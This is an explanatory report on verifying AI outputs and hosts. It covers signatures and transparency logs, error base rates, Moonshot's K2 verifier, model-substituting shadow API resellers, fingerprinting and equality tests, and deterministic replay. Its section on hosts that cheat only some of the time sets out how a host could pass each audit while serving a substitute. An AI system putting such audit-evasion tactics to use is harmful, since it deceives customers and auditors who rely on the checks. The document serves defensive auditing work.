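# Checking the reliability and integrity of AI outputs that are reused across networks

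## What can be checked about an AI output

An AI output is anything an AI system returns, such as text, an image, code, a number or a call to another program. People and software often pass these outputs on. One company trains a model, another (the host) runs it and sells access, and customers use the answers in their own reports, websites and programs. Some of those customers are AI agents, systems in which a language model repeatedly plans a task, acts on it with software tools and observes the result. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

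The host may run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, someone may change the text at any transfer, and the model may have been wrong to begin with. An output has integrity if the stated source produced it and nobody has altered it since. Its provenance is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Reliability is how often outputs are right or fit for their use. Cryptography helps a good deal with integrity and provenance, but much less with reliability.

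### One answer in four organisations

Suppose a haulage firm wants to know whether its lorries can cross a certain bridge. Its agent asks a host that advertises a well-known model, which replies, "The bridge takes lorries of up to 18 tonnes, except during repair works from October to March." The agent shortens this to "Bridge limit: 18 tonnes" and sends it to a delivery company, whose agent routes a 17-tonne lorry over the bridge in November. A website for drivers then publishes the limit and names the model as the source.

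A driver who reads that page can ask whether the named model produced the text, whether the text has changed since, and whether it is right. The driver can't answer any of these questions from the website alone. The host may have run a different model. The summary left out the repair works, so the wording has certainly changed, though nobody meant any harm. The figure of "18 tonnes" is correct in July but not in November.

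Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the county's engineers lowered the weight limit to 12 tonnes last week, but the model's answer still gives the old limit. If the host attaches a valid digital signature to that answer, anyone can confirm that it came from the host and has not been altered, even though the number is wrong. Now suppose a driver who has just passed the new road sign sends a colleague an unsigned text message, "it's 12 now". The message is correct, although the colleague cannot prove who wrote it or whether someone edited it.

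W3C, which sets standards for the web, describes a format for signed claims in its draft *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023). The draft states that verifying a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signature can still pass verification after people have found the signed information unreliable. A signature can also expire while what it covers remains valid.

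Knowing who produced a document does not establish that its contents are accurate. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a $290,000 report for the Australian government, which published it on a departmental website. Readers needed no cryptographic proof to know that the report was Deloitte's, yet Fortune (2025) reported that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A follow-up in Fortune (2025) added that Deloitte disclosed the use of a generative AI system in a revised version.

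Knowing that AI produced an output does not establish whether the output is correct. Marchal and colleagues point out that many uses of generative AI are harmless, such as removing the background from a photograph, while a genuine photograph can mislead when someone takes it out of context.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

Checks on the source of a text depend on how a language model writes. It works in tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. For each next token the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. With logits *z* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

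*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the only plausible tokens after "lorries of up to" are "18", with a logit of 2, and "12", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "18" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero, by convention, the software picks the token with the highest logit.

An honest host with the right model can therefore give "18" to one customer and "12" to the next. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives this as one reason why checking an agent at a single moment is incomplete. A checker who compared two answers word for word would accuse honest hosts. Workable methods either compare many answers statistically or use the logits, which carry far more information about a model than the one token drawn from them. But hosts often don't share the full logits.

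### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer derives from data of any length. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code. If someone changes "18" to "48" in a text, its code changes completely, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. A recipient who already has the right hash can therefore detect any change to the text. However, an attacker who can replace both the text and the hash before they reach the recipient will go unnoticed.

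A digital signature protects against that attacker. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that the owner of the secret key signed exactly this text. The recipient still has to believe that nobody has stolen the secret key and that it belongs to the organisation named as its owner. The evidence of ownership is usually a certificate, which is itself a statement signed by an authority that the recipient must also trust.

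Some systems also keep a public log of signed statements, so that nobody can quietly withdraw or rewrite one. *SCITT Architecture* (Birkholz, 2023), an early draft of the 2026 standard, names the Merkle tree as one way to build such a log. In a log of eight records, the operator hashes each record to get a code, then hashes the codes in pairs to get four, then two, then one, called the root. Anyone who holds the root can confirm that a given record is in the log by recomputing the path from that record to the root, which requires only three other codes, or about twenty in a log of a million records. Changing any old record changes the root, so anyone who kept a copy of the old root can detect the change.

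In the finished standard, the operator issues a signed receipt to show that a statement is in the log. Birkholz and colleagues caution that a log makes dishonest issuers accountable but does not stop them. In the bridge example, the host could not later deny having signed "18 tonnes".

### Error rates and the base rate

Checking a signature gives a yes or a no, but many other checks give a score, such as how far a batch of answers departs from those of the named model. Someone then has to set the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of sound items wrongly flagged.

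Researchers often summarize a scoring test with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test with an AUC of 0.9 ranks nine such pairs in ten correctly. The AUC is useful for comparing tests, but it isn't enough to work out how many flags will be false, because that also depends on the threshold and the base rate (how common bad cases are).

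The effect of the base rate is larger than most people expect. Take 100,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 1,000, are tampered with. A check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It finds 950 of the tampered outputs. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 sound ones. Of the 1,940 flags, 950 are right, which is 49%. So a check that sounds excellent on paper is wrong about half the time when it raises an alarm. With the same check and other base rates, the picture changes a great deal:

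| Tampered outputs per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

At a base rate of 1%, the designers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1% for nine flags in ten to be correct. They could instead run a second, equally accurate check on the flagged outputs alone. On average, that would leave about 900 correct flags and only 10 false ones, provided the two checks make mistakes independently. If both checks wrongly flag the same sound outputs, the second adds little. A user can rely on this check far more to clear an output than to accuse somebody, because only 50 of the 98,060 unflagged outputs in the worked example are bad.

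### How reuse makes checking harder

Even a faithful summary breaks a signature, because the host signed the exact sentence that the model wrote and the shortened version has a different hash. The haulage firm's agent can sign its own version so that readers can see who wrote which words, but neither signature shows that the summary kept the original meaning. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) lists the loss of subtle safety constraints among the risks when agents condense what they have read. It also describes agents that run out of working memory, lose a fact such as a user's allergy, and then propose something harmful.

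Human writers make the same kind of mistake with AI text. The technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article after a source disputed quotations that it attributed to him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*, an author reportedly said that he had inadvertently used an AI paraphrase of the source's words as quotes. In a note that 404 Media reproduced, the site's editor-in-chief called the quotations fabricated. Once the paraphrase was presented as quotation, readers could not tell the difference without checking the source's original words.

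Checking an output against its source is often impossible for the person who doubts it. The driver, for example, has only a web page. To test whether the named model wrote the sentence, the driver would need the model, the exact question, the temperature and other settings, and preferably the logits. The host, which is the party under suspicion, holds most of this. Documents from the developer do not replace this evidence. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one on the card. They also write that a credential for running software "authenticates the container and not the content".

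Control also weakens at each organisational boundary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation that runs every agent can inspect the whole system. Several organisations under agreed rules can each inspect only their own part and must rely on the agreement for the rest. On the open internet, where the bridge limit ends up, there is no central authority to ask.

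A wrong answer in one chat misleads one reader, but a mistake can reach many more people when other systems reuse it. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that linked agents turn such an error into mistaken payments, corrupted databases or a series of failures in services that rely on one another's outputs. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that compiles a report on market sentiment, takes a fictional story about a company's collapse from social media, and presents it as news, which other systems then spread. Someone who later checks the claim would find many pages that agree because they all derive from the same fictional story.

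### Proposals for an ecosystem of many agents

Several groups now argue that users checking outputs separately cannot keep up, and that agents need shared infrastructure. Marchal and colleagues give one of the fuller outlines. Each agent would carry an unforgeable credential with details such as its owner, model version and main training data. Signed records would track a piece of content from step to step, as signed media records already do for photographs. When one agent queries another, a tamper-proof log would record the exact query, its purpose and the asker's credentials. The second agent would sign its reply and briefly explain how it reached it. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs, decide, and log its own reasoning. Such records would at least make it possible to trace the bridge's missing repair works to the agent that dropped them.

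The proposals differ on whom to trust to issue credentials. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) gives agents identities anchored in a shared ledger, and its security depends on both sides trusting the ledger and the issuers. *Beyond DNS* (2025) leaves more to the user, who could accept only certain authorities or require two independent audits. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an agent's reputation would be the sum of credentials from many issuers, so that outsiders could audit it. The underlying format is settled because W3C has adopted its credentials model as a full standard, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

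There are fewer measurements of such systems than designs for them. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a system that checks an agent's certificate and compares its model, tools and instructions with an approved version before letting the agent act. They simulated a federation of organisations and staged 14 kinds of attack. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%. The clearest gain was against attackers who secretly swapped the agent's model, which always succeeded without the check and never with it. But the whole simulation ran inside one program, so no signatures were sent over a real network, and a panel of AI models judged the outcomes. The system also inspects an agent's set-up only where a request first enters the federation, not when other agents receive the request later, which limits its use for long chains.

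Existing standards, taken together, do not yet provide such a system. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main candidates and found none that covers an agent's identity from enrolment to accountability. The gaps are worst when one agent delegates to another, which then delegates to a third. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly conclude that the two best-known protocols for connecting agents, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let systems work together but do not make delegation trustworthy. Marchal and colleagues also concede an objection in principle, that a record of who wrote what, and on whose authority, can be used for surveillance.

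Most of these methods check where an output came from and whether it has been altered. To check whether it is correct, Zhu and Cai ask for evidence other than the model's own report that it succeeded, which in the bridge example means the county's records or the road sign. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes software that would trace any claim back through its citations to the original data, and another tool that would score people and organisations on how accurate their past statements turned out to be. Forethought estimates that assessing one track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and considers the technology more or less feasible already. It expects social obstacles to be more difficult, since unreliable sources would have a strong incentive to attack the ratings or set up rival ones.

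## Kimi K2 and shadow APIs: testing whether a host serves the model it names

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its Kimi K2 language models, so any host can run them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the models' performance as inconsistent across hosts, with no easy way for customers to check. The company built a test to find these differences, which mostly come from honest mistakes. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, have examined a less transparent market, in which some sellers may be deceiving customers about which model they run.

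### How Moonshot tests a host

Moonshot's verifier mainly tests tool calls. To search the web, for example, K2 writes a short structured request with the search terms, and the customer's software runs the search and returns the results. Agents depend on these calls, and a program can check them far more easily than it can judge an essay.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a public version of the test, which replays 2,000 recorded conversations, half of Moonshot's full set. Each conversation comes with a list of tools that the model may use. The verifier sends the host exactly what Moonshot's official service received and checks whether the host's model makes the same choice between calling a tool and replying in ordinary text. For example, if a user asks about the weight limit on a bridge, the verifier counts a missed call when the official model searched the county's records but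 the host's version answers from memory.

Two percentages summarize the comparison. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that fall on conversations where the official service also called a tool. Recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host matches. The verifier combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that calls tools at every opportunity has high recall but poor precision, and F1 is high only when both are high. Moonshot's rough pass mark is an F1 of 0.73. A pass mark of 1 would be unrealistic because K2 samples its tokens at random, so its decision to call a tool would sometimes differ between runs of the same prompt.

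The last step validates each call against the tool's schema, which specifies what the tool accepts. If a search tool requires a list of search terms, a call without one fails. Neither step compares the content of the calls with the official ones, so a host whose model searches for the wrong bridge still receives a perfect score.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives these results for the K2 Thinking model on 15 November 2025:

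| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| InfiniAI | 1,827 | 1,825 | 99.89% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 98.96% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.95% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,878 | 1,798 | 95.74% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.52% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.22% |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.14% |

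SGLang and vLLM are open-source programs for running models, not companies. Agents often make many calls in a row. If errors are independent and 87% of a host's calls are valid, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 6% chance that all of them are valid, compared with 98% at InfiniAI. Fireworks made no malformed calls, but it made 13% fewer calls than the official service. Only the F1 comparison can show whether those missing calls matter.

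Other open models have had the same trouble. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 32 times on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% at eight hosts but 83.3% at Google Vertex and 80.0% at Amazon. Two of the eight, Groq and Azure, had only recently improved to 93.3%.

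### Three faults in one deployment

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer ran an earlier K2 model on vLLM and sent it the verifier's 4,000 requests. Moonshot's official service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid, and the vLLM version made only 218 valid calls. The developer traced most of the gap to three faults.

Before a chat model can answer, software has to turn the conversation into one continuous text, which should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM left the marker out because, for security reasons, it passes on only the settings that a model's template explicitly declares, and K2's template had not declared the one that adds the marker. Without the marker, K2 often just continued the conversation as plain text.

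The second fault was that vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and K2's template then copied the list's programming notation into the conversation, which confused the model. The third was in how calls were labeled. K2 should label a call in the form "functions.search:2", but when a conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". vLLM then discarded the call, even though it was otherwise correct. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model reads them.

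After the repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000 out of 1,325, with an F1 of 0.84. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the customer had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that spell the name of an available tool, but vLLM had no equivalent.

K2's weights did not change while the number of usable calls more than quadrupled, so a hash of the weight files would have matched Moonshot's both before and after the increase. A host can therefore run exactly the model it names and still provide a much worse service than the official one.

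Moonshot AI expanded the verifier in 2026. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which the company released with the Kimi K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of the bad scores that users had reported to misused settings such as temperature. The first of six checks therefore confirms that the host enforces the correct settings, and a host must pass it before continuing. The second is a five-minute test of reading text in images, and the third covers a wider range of visual questions. The fourth uses AIME problems that need very long answers, because short tests can miss memory faults and damage from quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save cost. The fifth is the tool-call test, and the sixth is a full programming task for agents, which Moonshot has not released.

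A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will repeat it every week. Moonshot plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts and to give hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

Moonshot designs this test, supplies the reference answers and competes with the hosts that it ranks, but anyone can rerun the published parts. Because the recorded conversations are public, a dishonest host could recognize them and send only those to a carefully configured copy of K2. The verifier is therefore best suited to hosts that want to pass honestly.

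### When the official service is wrong

These comparisons treat the developer's own service as the standard, but that service can fail too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August the company began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

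Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

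Small faults of this kind are also hard for outsiders to catch. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 100 independent requests had a 55% chance of encountering the fault at least once, and would then have had to notice it. In practice, the requests weren't independent, because a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. One auditor could therefore have seen many bad answers and another none. Anthropic says about 30% of people who used its programming tool, Claude Code, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

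Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The service that other companies query directly was unaffected, so an audit of that service would not have detected the problem.

### Resellers of closed models

Anyone who doubts that a host is serving K2 can download the weights and compare outputs. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so their customers cannot make this comparison. Customers in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, also cannot reach OpenAI's service directly, and resellers sell them access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell indirect access to closed models in restricted regions, using the reseller's own credentials, without documenting where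 the requests go.

To find these services, the CISPA team searched code from papers accepted at two 2024 conferences for programs that kept an official model name but replaced the official web address with another. They then searched GitHub for more projects with the same addresses. They found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them, and 116 of those papers had passed peer review. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

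Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. An endpoint is the address at which a host answers requests for one named model. The team used LLMmap to identify the models. It sends a few carefully designed questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. A recognizable pattern of answers is called a behavioural fingerprint. LLMmap reports the closest known model and a distance, which is small when the answers fit that model well.

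At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), LLMmap's closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. On a controlled set of endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap had wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates held in the market, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 11 mismatches.

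The eleven failures vary in seriousness. In four cases the fingerprint pointed to a small open model from another company, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini, for which the reseller charged 9% more than the official price. In two others it pointed to a larger model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as a way to save money. The remaining five pointed to a different version or a non-reasoning variant from the same developer.

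Zhang and colleagues caution that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity". For example, the endpoints that two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, a much smaller drop than the researchers expected from such a swap. They suggest that a substitute can score close to the advertised model on standard tests. LLMmap may also have named the wrong substitute, since it can choose only from the models in its database, or the resellers may have sent some requests to the real GPT-5. The distances were large (20.9 and 23.5, against 13.1 for the official service), so the two services probably did differ from the official one in some way, though outsiders can't tell how.

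The worst drop in quality occurred with Gemini-2.5-flash, even though all three resellers' endpoints matched its fingerprint. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the model scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the model with its reasoning disabled or sharply reduced to save money. Such a service would pass an identity check and still give a doctor who relied on it wrong answers most of the time.

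Research that relies on these services may also be wrong. One experiment used a known technique to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into answering harmful requests. The official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' about 0.67, so a safety researcher who bought access from a reseller would have underestimated the risk. Price had no measurable relation to the loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one.

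A newer audit suggests that resellers are most tempted to substitute another model when the one they advertise is expensive. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, tested 42 endpoints on eleven resale platforms. It flagged 12, and ten of those were for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive closed models in the sample. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash looked genuine on every platform that sold them.

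### Comparing two sets of answers

LLMmap asks which known model an endpoint most resembles. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, asks only whether two services give the same distribution of answers. The auditor sends the same questions many times to the suspect host and to a reference, such as the official service or a local copy of the model. The test then compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

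MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the host, *k* measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical.

In the simplest case, an answer is one word and *k* is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference gives the bridge's limit as "18" in 73% of answers and "12" in the rest, while the host gives "18" in 88%. The average similarity is 0.606 within the reference's answers, 0.789 within the host's and 0.675 between them, so MMD² is about 0.045. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them randomly into two new sets, recomputes MMD², and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the original figure exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, the test rejects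 the host. Detecting a difference this large 80% of the time takes roughly 100 answers from each side.

But in the earlier bridge example, a single model also produces 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. A host serving the right model at a different temperature would therefore fail the test. Model equality testing compares longer answers character by character, so it is sensitive to other harmless changes too.

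*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model equality testing wrongly rejects a model when only the system prompt has changed. A system prompt is a hidden instruction that hosts often place before the customer's message. The study tested five small open models with unchanged weights, each with three system prompts ranging from a single space to a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The test wrongly rejected the model in 10 of the 15 cases. With the single space, it rejected three of the five models.

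Gao and colleagues' best-known result was that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the reference. Many later papers cite it as evidence of substitution. Given the experiment with system prompts, it is safer to conclude only that those endpoints behaved differently, since some hosts may have served the named model with their own instructions added. The test also missed 19% of real swaps in the CISPA team's controlled trial, with a set of 600 requests.

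*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to be harder for a host to recognize. Repeating one question a hundred times is conspicuous, so the method sends each question to the host only once, as the 2025 version of the paper explains. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model locally and generates many answers to the same question. The auditor scores each answer by how likely the genuine model would have been to choose each of its tokens, then finds where the host's answer ranks among the local ones.

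With 99 local answers, an answer from the same model is equally likely to take any of 100 positions, so over many questions the positions should spread evenly. If the host's answers cluster at one end, it is probably running something else. Zhu and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods for the same number of requests, including for quantized models. However, the auditor needs token probabilities from the reference, which usually means having the weights, so the test is of little use for most closed models. System prompts can also cause false rejections. Wang and colleagues found them in 8 of their 15 cases, including all five models with the longest instruction.

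### Random numbers and choices of tool

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. Asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used these preferences as a fingerprint for each model. He asked 165 models ten such questions, about numbers, colours, animals and so on, in four languages. Collecting the 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

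To verify a host, the auditor compares the spread of the host's answers with the spread from a trusted service. The method needs only text, and an audit takes about 120 to 240 requests with one-word answers. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, which means that the threshold can be set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, the rate was 10.6%.

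An error rate of 7.3% is good for a test that costs a few cents, but too high to justify accusing a host. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints ran the wrong model, the test would flag about 93 of them along with 66 that ran the right one, so about four in ten flags would be false. The figure also comes from comparing two halves of one model's answers, largely collected under the same conditions. When Bruckner compared different hosts of the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. He presents his anomalies as statistical deviations that may have innocent causes. In one of them, an endpoint sold as Palmyra X5, the company Writer's own model, gave answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning changes the distribution of answers.

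Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, checks which tool a model picks when several would work. For example, the auditor might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer it three calendar tools with equivalent descriptions, in random order. Models have consistent preferences among such tools, and these preferences seem to persist when the surrounding text changes. The auditor asks 20 questions 50 times each, which takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar, then uses the one-word formula from the bridge example to compare the model's choices with those of a reference.

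AgentProv distinguished the models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 small open models, and it never rejected a model compared with itself. In the test with system prompts, it gave one false alarm in 15. It also works when a host returns only the tool call and discards any text, whereas the other tests fail in that case.

Its results on the open market are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and model equality testing one. To check whether hidden instructions explained the disagreement, they compared the number of input tokens each host reported with the number they had sent. Five endpoints reported extra tokens, which is consistent with hidden instructions, and AgentProv accepted four of these. However, it also accepted a Qwen3-8B endpoint that reported no extra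 tokens and that both other tests rejected. AgentProv may have ignored a harmless difference or missed an important one, and only the host knows which.

Token counts alone can't settle such a case. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test that used them to identify a model's family worked perfectly on the data used to develop it but detected only half of the related pairs in new data.

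### Hosts that cheat only some of the time

All of these tests judge a host by its responses to the auditor's requests. A host that recognizes those requests can send them to the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper substitute. Some tests make this harder than others.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the host | How a host could pass while cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text answers and a database of known models | 8 in the original method; Zhang and colleagues advise at least 24 | Recognize the unusual questions |
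| Model equality testing | Text answers and a reference service or copy | 600 in the CISPA team's controlled trial | Recognize repeated questions, or use a very similar model |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text answers and a reference that gives token probabilities | One per question | Mix genuine and substitute answers at random |
| Single-token fingerprint | One-word answers and a trusted reference service | About 120 to 240 | Recognize requests for random choices |
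| AgentProv | Tool calls and a reference service or copy | 1,000 | Recognize the questions, or serve the genuine model about half the time |

Rewording the questions makes them harder to recognize. Bruckner relies on this defence, since there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but he leaves it to future work to show that the fingerprint stays the same when the wording changes. Wang and colleagues tested a related trick by training a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 questions. The copy passed on those questions but failed on 12 new ones, which is a good reason for auditors to keep some questions private.

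A host can also substitute a cheaper model at random, without recognizing which requests are tests. Wang and colleagues simulated a host that sold GPT-4o but answered some requests with GPT-4o-mini. AgentProv detected the substitution when 40% of the answers came from GPT-4o, but missed it at 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it missed the substitution even at 40%. A host that uses the genuine model for half of its requests saves less money, but its customers still get the wrong model for the other half.

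Two recent methods are aimed at these weaknesses. *API-TAIL* (2026) first finds the temperature that best fits a host's answers, to allow for honest differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still look improbable for the genuine model and compares that count with the range from legitimate set-ups. With a few hundred requests, it detected hosts that substituted only 10% of answers, and it produced no more false alarms than intended on 26 honest endpoints. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is designed for hosts that reveal no probabilities. It estimates the probabilities by repeating short requests, and separately measures the worst of about 20 long answers, since a host's answers may be fine on average but occasionally very bad.

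Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into ordinary traffic every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change models overnight. They also want researchers to publish the exact address they used and the date.

None of this stops a host from recognizing the auditor instead of the questions, for example by account, and giving that account the genuine model. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out such switching, and proposes that hosts attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. In a 2025 study of model substitution, Cai and colleagues instead evaluated enclaves, protected parts of a processor that can attest which program they are running. A less demanding option is for the host to share the random seed used to generate an answer, so that someone with the model's weights can rerun the computation on a customer's actual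 request.

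## Token-DiFR: replaying a model's computation to check its output

The most direct way to check an answer is to run the same model on the same question and compare the two texts. But an honest host and an honest checker often get different texts, even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article, the American AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

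*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replay method that tolerates such differences but still detects when a host has changed the model. The name is short for "divergence from reference".

### Why the same model gives different answers

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number in a model, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result from 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for each token, and some of these small rounding differences reach the logits.

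The order of the additions changes because hosts process many customers' requests in batches. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up the sums differently for large and small batches. A busy server can therefore compute slightly different logits from a less busy one. If two tokens have almost the same logit, this difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

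The same request can produce different numbers because the number of other customers using the system varies. Many engineers instead blame the GPU's parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines reject this explanation because they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same numbers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

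### What deterministic kernels solve

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, but the company had not put much work into optimizing them.

Other developers have looked for solutions with less overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in windows of fixed size and rolls back any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the GPU always handles the same shapes. Its developers ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch, and got identical tokens and probabilities. But this test could have missed later differences, because each answer had at most eight tokens and the answers about Feynman did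 not diverge until the 103rd.

If the host and the checker both have such a system, the checker can rerun a request and compare hashes. *EigenAI* (2026) reports testing this on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens together matched in all 10,000 runs. Logits from an H100 and an older A100 differed by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change a hash completely, so the paper proposes a separate pool of verifiers for each type of GPU.

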